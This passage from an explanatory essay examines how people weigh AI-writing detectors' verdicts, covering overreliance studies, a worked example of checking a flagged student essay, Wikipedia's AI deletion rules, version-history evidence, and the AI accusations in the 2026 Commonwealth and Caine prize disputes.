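| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

*Differences are in percentage points.*

The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so when Theta gave only an answer, people agreed more often with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. People agreed more often with the right answers than with the wrong ones only when Theta gave sources.

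Explanations can raise overall accuracy even when they increase overreliance. If Theta had been right 95% of the time, these figures imply that explanations would have raised participants' accuracy from about 65% to 75%, because participants who saw them also accepted more correct answers. But a detector's mistakes harm wrongly accused students, and explanations made Theta's mistakes harder to catch.

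The effect of explanations probably carries over to detectors that write out their reasons, since those reasons are just as fluent. The benefit of sources probably doesn't carry over, because the links in Kim and colleagues' study led to real and mostly accurate pages that addressed the question, and a professor can't find out from a web page who wrote an essay. Even with such links available, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

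A result more useful for detection is that people agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it didn't (83.3%). One response, for instance, contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Professors could catch similar errors in a detector's reasons, such as READER's claim that a cat food review emphasised convenience, because the text is in front of them. They would have more trouble with a reason that describes the text correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

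*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with plain extracts. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly taken from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an LLM's explanation of the answer. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the whole article and worked faster. People with the explanations were also fast but noticed fewer errors.

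For the explanations in that experiment, the researchers prompted an LLM to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes produced an objection instead. TELL also generates its label, "AI" or "human", before the reason. The comparison supports marking passages without commentary, but only to a limited extent, because a paragraph can prove that an animal lives in Scotland and not Canada, while a marked passage can't prove who wrote it.

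*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from explanations. In the study, 208 people checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open two evidence documents with one click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain.

| Participants saw | Followed a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
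|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in reliance were not statistically significant, though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. Participants given explanations opened less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence helped participants judge the system's output critically. All participants had that access, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

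Several participants also said that statistics made evidence more credible, although they didn't know where the statistics came from. The decimals that TELL prints beside each passage could have the same effect.

How easy an answer is to check explains much of the variation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies how LLMs rely on the output of other software, summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase people's overreliance but reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute.

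Most evidence of AI writing is not much easier to evaluate than the writing itself. A professor can quickly confirm that an essay's sentences are balanced, but deciding whether balanced sentences point to AI takes nearly the same knowledge as judging the essay without help. Letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets are an exception, because they are easy to miss while reading but easy to confirm once marked.

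### Judging before seeing the verdict

A professor may read an essay differently once she has seen it labelled "AI". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human to identical texts labelled as AI, even when the labels were wrong. A detector's verdict is also a label, and it could make an ordinary phrase look suspicious.

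One remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the system's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces overreliance in other kinds of decision. It also turns the professor's reading into separate evidence, and the results from Russell and colleagues' first batch suggest what that evidence is worth. Take a flag that has a 77% chance of being right, as in the pile of 1,000 essays:

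| Reader who judged the essay first | Reader also thought "AI" | Reader thought "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely uses LLMs for writing | 79% | 75% |
| Uses them often | 99% | 20% |

*Chance that the flag is right, assuming that the reader's errors are independent of the detector's.*

An inexperienced reader's opinion hardly changes the odds that a text is AI-written, whichever answer she gives. Asking her to commit to an answer before seeing the detector's result could make her final judgment worse, because inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study were confident, and she may defend a guess against a good detector. An experienced reader's opinion is very informative, although the table exaggerates its value if she and the detector react to the same features. The order of steps therefore matters most for people who have already shown, on texts of known origin, that they can tell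 AI text from human text.

Another proposal, which Warren and colleagues describe as "evaluative AI", is to give evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending either. TELL and the prompt used with general-purpose models come close to this, since both list signs of a human writer alongside signs of AI, but they also give a verdict. Hiding the verdict would make users weigh the evidence themselves, which inexperienced readers do badly. A balanced display can also make a clear case look uncertain, for example by listing three reasons on each side when the detector is almost certainly right.

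A detector can avoid some mistakes by abstaining, or giving no verdict, when its score is inconclusive. Turnitin does something similar when it replaces low percentages with an asterisk. However, abstaining can't help a student who wrote their own essay but got a score of 99%, because that score looks conclusive.

Users can also abstain. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants could either use the system's verdict or do more research. They chose research for 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones, and were more cautious when the system reported low certainty. For a professor, doing more research on a correct flag takes some time, whereas dismissing it would let a student off.

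The effort each option takes will affect what people choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The same tendency could affect how professors handle a detector's flags. They will probably uphold too many if one click sends a flag to the misconduct office and dismissing it requires a written justification. If pursuing a flag means weeks of meetings, they may drop correct ones whatever the evidence looks like.

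## From evidence to a decision about a writer

Professors, editors and prize juries make decisions about writers as well as texts. Before penalising anyone, they need to combine the detector's evidence with information the detector didn't have: the applicable rules, comparable writing by other people, and the writer's drafts and own account.

### One flagged essay, step by step

Suppose a history professor lets students use AI to correct grammar but not to draft. A detector flags an essay on cholera in Victorian London and lists five observations, which she checks first:

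| Detector's observation | What the professor finds |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs end on the topic's wider significance | True of five paragraphs out of six |
| Claims are hedged | True |
| Sentences come in balanced pairs | True |
| The essay is vague about dates | False, since it gives eleven |
| It cites a 1987 book that doesn't exist | The book exists but came out in 1978 |

*Invented example.*

The last two no longer count against the student. A wrong year is an ordinary mistake, and a detector without web access, like the models that Desai and colleagues tested, can't verify that a book doesn't exist.

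The other three are true, so she needs to know how common they are among comparable writers. She has 40 essays that students wrote on the same question before ChatGPT's release, and she gets an LLM to write 40 more from her assignment sheet. Each feature appears in 60% of the AI essays and 20% of the students', so each one alone multiplies the odds of AI use by 3. Multiplying the three factors gives 27, but the features aren't independent, because all three tend to come with a formal style:

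| | AI essays | Student essays | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| All three, if they were independent | 21.6% | 0.8% | 27 |
| All three, as she actually counts them | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |

If we ignore the detector's score and start from a base rate of 5%, a factor of 27 would mean a 59% chance of AI use, while the real factor of 3.3 means 15%. That figure is rough, because six essays out of 40 could reflect a true share anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

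The comparison essays have to come from writers working in the same form. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) discusses the accusation that stories by prizewinning authors from former colonies follow a formula. If many human authors do follow one, finding its features in a story is weak evidence that AI wrote it.

The professor then asks the student for his notes and version history, and sends him the observations before they meet so that he can prepare. His first-year essays are plainer than this one, which could mean AI use or a year of teaching. In the meeting, she asks about choices that the finished essay doesn't reveal, such as which sources he read and dropped. He explains the paragraph endings by showing her own handout, where she tells students to link each paragraph back to the question. The version history shows nine hours of typing over six days and one paste of 180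 words. He says he had a chatbot fix the grammar of that paragraph, and his notes contain the original, with the same claims in rougher sentences.

She still has to decide whether he broke the rule. If "correcting grammar" includes recasting whole sentences, he did what the course allowed. If the course never defined it, she would be punishing him for her own unclear rule. Do argues that the burden of proof should rest with the process and not with the accused student. By that standard, she needs grounds to uphold the flag.

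### Evidence that an outsider can check

An appeal panel won't have heard that conversation, so it matters how much of the case other people can verify. This table runs from the easiest evidence to check to the hardest:

| Evidence | How an outsider checks it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover chatbot phrase | Read the text | The writer is quoting a chatbot |
| Nonexistent reference | Search catalogues and databases | The writer copied a garbled citation |
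| Version history | Inspect the record, if the writer kept one | A large paste came from the writer's notes |
| Style | Compare many texts of known origin | The writer writes that way |

Wikipedia's rules for quick deletion rely on the first two. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted rule G15, which lets administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives "Up to my last training update" as an example of a phrase that qualifies an article for deletion. Citations to papers that don't exist or are unrelated to the topic, such as beetle research in an article on computer science, also qualify it.

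According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule covers pages that only an LLM could plausibly have produced and that apparently had no reasonable human review. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists many stylistic features, such as promotional language and inflated claims of significance, but editors may not speedily delete a page based on these alone.

The guide also warns editors who rely on their own judgment that if they tag ten pages as AI-written, they have probably made one mistake. It cites research in which heavy LLM users judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. But the share of tags that are wrong also depends on how many of the pages are AI-written. If AI wrote 5% of the pages an editor reads, about two-thirds of the tags would be wrong at that accuracy.

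Invented references are useful evidence because they are a fault no matter who or what wrote the text. A journal or professor can reject a paper for them without deciding whether AI was involved, and an innocent writer can respond by producing the source. But people who read an AI text carefully before submitting it will remove the chatbot phrases and fix the references, so disputes about polished writing usually depend on version history and style.

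In March 2026, the English Wikipedia went further and banned editors from using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, except for copyediting and translation. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them revert that person's other edits without reviewing each one, provided those edits match the known AI edits in timing and pattern. Any editor can restore the text after checking it and its sources. Wikipedia can tolerate some mistaken removals because they are easy to reverse, unlike a public accusation.

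### Records of the writing process

Many word processors save earlier versions of a document, and specialised software can log every keystroke. These records can show when each passage appeared, whether the writer typed or pasted it, and how it changed.

A version history was part of the evidence in *Harris v. Adams*, a 2024 case in which a Massachusetts high-school student's parents asked a federal court to make his school change a grade and clear his record. Turnitin had flagged his history project. The version history showed about 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for most of his classmates, and the project cited books that don't exist. The judge denied a preliminary order. The school had so much other evidence that the case didn't test whether a detector's score would have been enough on its own.

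In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), who sells software for this purpose, argues that universities should assess drafts as well as the final essay because a paraphrasing tool can't fake a history of thought. That claim is too strong. A student can retype a chatbot's answer by hand or ask the chatbot for a series of rough drafts. A long record with abandoned paragraphs and changes of mind is harder to fake, so it is good evidence in the writer's favor, but not proof. Even an honest record can't show where the ideas came from, because someone who writes in their own words from an AI-generated outline will leave the same record of typing and revision as anyone else.

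Process records also reveal more than authorship, including when students work, what they deleted and how well they spell. The burden falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong, especially those who draft on paper or move between several programs. If a school treats a missing record as suspicious, it in effect makes students prove their innocence. The school can reduce these problems by telling students before the assignment what to keep, letting them hold their own records and asking for the records only after a detector flags their work.

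Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned users who paste text carrying hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning gives them a chance to reconsider before anyone accuses them of using AI.

### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

In May 2026, *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Tashfia (2026), in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, recounts that readers pointed to stylistic features they associated with AI, and many shared detector results. Someone then ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, without the writers' express permission, as Kejera notes. Pangram flagged Nazir's story and two others. According to Scroll.in, the reported AI shares for the other two were 100% for a story by John Edward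 DeMicoli of Malta and 88% for one by Sharon Aruparayil of India.

Razmi Farook heads the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) gives the foundation's reasons for not using detectors: entries are unpublished, and uploading them would raise problems of consent and ownership. Farook said that until a reliable method existed, the prize had to work "on the principle of trust".

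A month later, the foundation cleared all the regional winners. Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) describes detailed discussions with each writer and a review of working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The foundation still ran no detector. The need for consent is a good reason not to upload unpublished entries to one, but a weaker reason for winning stories that anyone could read in *Granta*.

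DeMicoli told WhosWho.mt (2026) that evidence of how his story developed carries far more weight than a detector's result. Drafts do have the advantage of being specific to his story. But Farook's statement summarises the evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders have to trust the foundation's reading. The foundation was also reviewing its own prize and consulted the judges who had picked the winners.

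Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The foundation has since postponed opening entries for the next prize until January 2027 so it can review its rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

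The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute that autumn. The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won on 6 October, and five days later Vauhini Vara accused him in *The Atlantic* of using AI, according to CNN's *An impossible argument to win* (2026). Pangram had flagged his whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem. In the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, said she first heard of the allegation two days before the article appeared. She wished the magazine had investigated further before publishing. Vara cited Pangram's own research showing that it is rarely wrong.

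The prize's review took about a month. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that investigators interviewed the people involved, compared drafts and timestamps, and established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours. The prize cleared him in November. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and from the publishers who submit stories.

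*The Atlantic* defended its article to NPR by pointing out that Pangram rated all 25 previous winners 100% human. That is useful evidence about comparable writers, but 25 stories are too few to show that false flags are rare. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 11% of such stories, there would be about a 5% chance of 25 correct results in a row. The stronger argument comes from Pangram's much larger benchmarks, and it depends on how well their error rates apply to this kind of fiction:

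| Assumed false positive rate | Odds of AI use after the flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 24,000, as Pangram claims | About 1,200 to 1 |
| 0.5% | About 10 to 1 |

*Assumes a true positive rate of 97% and a 5% chance of AI use before the flag.*

For the odds to be even at Pangram's claimed rate, the drafts and interviews would have to be about 1,200 times more likely from a writer who worked alone than from one who used AI. At a rate of 0.5%, they would have to be only ten times more likely. Timestamps alone could hardly be strong enough evidence to meet the 1,200 figure, but detailed drafts and convincing answers might be. The investigators saw that material and found it clear enough to let the award stand. People who go by the score alone are relying on the benchmark rate.

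Some critics had also contrasted the story with Kundizeza's earlier work. He replied, in Mutsaka's *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), that writers use different styles and can improve a great deal in five or more years. The contrast would be informative only if someone knew how much writers usually change in that time. Earlier work can also support a writer's denial if it already has the supposedly artificial features.

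NPR also raises the question of who decides which texts to check. A detector can have the same error rate for every group and still be used unfairly. If people check one group's stories ten times as often, that group will get about ten times as many false flags. Wakatama calls the pattern of accusations racism.

### Writers who never get a hearing

Unlike Kundizeza, Sally McGraw had no accusation to answer. McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client and learned by email that several detectors had flagged it. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), she says she wrote it all herself. The client hired someone else but told NPR that the detectors weren't the deciding factor, citing experience and fit instead.

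Both accounts may be sincere, and nobody can tell how much the flags mattered. Even a person who combines a score with other impressions may not know how much the score influenced them. McGraw had no decision to appeal. She now avoids dashes, which she had used for decades, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that her writing will look human.

Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when so many AI-written stories arrived that he had to close submissions for a time. Clarke doesn't screen with detectors himself, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He thinks a suspicious submission should end in "rejection, not an accusation". Editors reject most stories anyway, so this protects writers' reputations. But a writer whose story a detector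 wrongly flagged may never learn why it was rejected.

### What the EU AI Act covers

European law may limit how schools use detectors. Su and colleagues quote the EU AI Act, which classes AI systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" as high-risk. Such systems must meet transparency and other requirements.

The wording clearly fits software that watches students in an exam, and it probably fits a detector that checks answers written in one. It doesn't settle whether a detector that checks take-home essays is covered. A take-home essay may count towards a grade just as an exam does, but "during tests" suggests a supervised event, and the detector examines the essay after the student has finished it.

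Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A school or vendor therefore needs to check which date now applies and whether its use of a detector counts as monitoring a test.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

A company that sells an evidence-based detector can blame any false accusation on the user who made the final decision, which would be unfair to a teacher who cannot measure the detector's error rate. The company is better placed to test the detector on different kinds of text, publish its known failures and keep old versions available for appeals. The school can set the threshold and the rules. Do suggests that the school also publish the false positive rate it assumes and work out what that rate means for its own number of submissions.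 The teacher is then responsible for checking the evidence against the course and the student, which only she can do.

In the Caine dispute, Pangram supplied a score, *The Atlantic* said it was raising a possibility, and the prize organizers had to find out what had happened. None of them took responsibility for a finding that Kundizeza had used AI, yet he spent a month under suspicion. He told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram result.

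Human discretion can also be less consistent than an accurate score. The Commonwealth and Caine prizes cleared their winners. The organisers of France's Prix Goncourt investigated the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, who denies using AI, and dropped his novel from their longlist. The evidence may have differed, but each organisation also chose its own procedure. A fixed threshold would treat every text alike. With the error rates Desai and colleagues found, it would rarely flag human writing, but it couldn't determine whether the AI use was allowed.

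Prize organizers could make their procedures more consistent without making the score decisive. They could run the same detector on every finalist's story before announcing a winner, with consent written into the entry rules. Finalists whose scores exceeded the threshold would all provide the same kinds of documents to reviewers who hadn't judged the stories. Checking every finalist would keep outsiders' suspicions from determining whose work gets checked.

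A more radical position is that assessment shouldn't depend on detection at all. Goldbach cites research by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which concluded that students can often use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect. A university can avoid much of the problem by having students write under supervision or explain their work aloud. But oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably, as Goldbach points out, and a supervised hour can't replace weeks of research and revision. These methods also don't help a literary prize with 7,806 entries from around the world.
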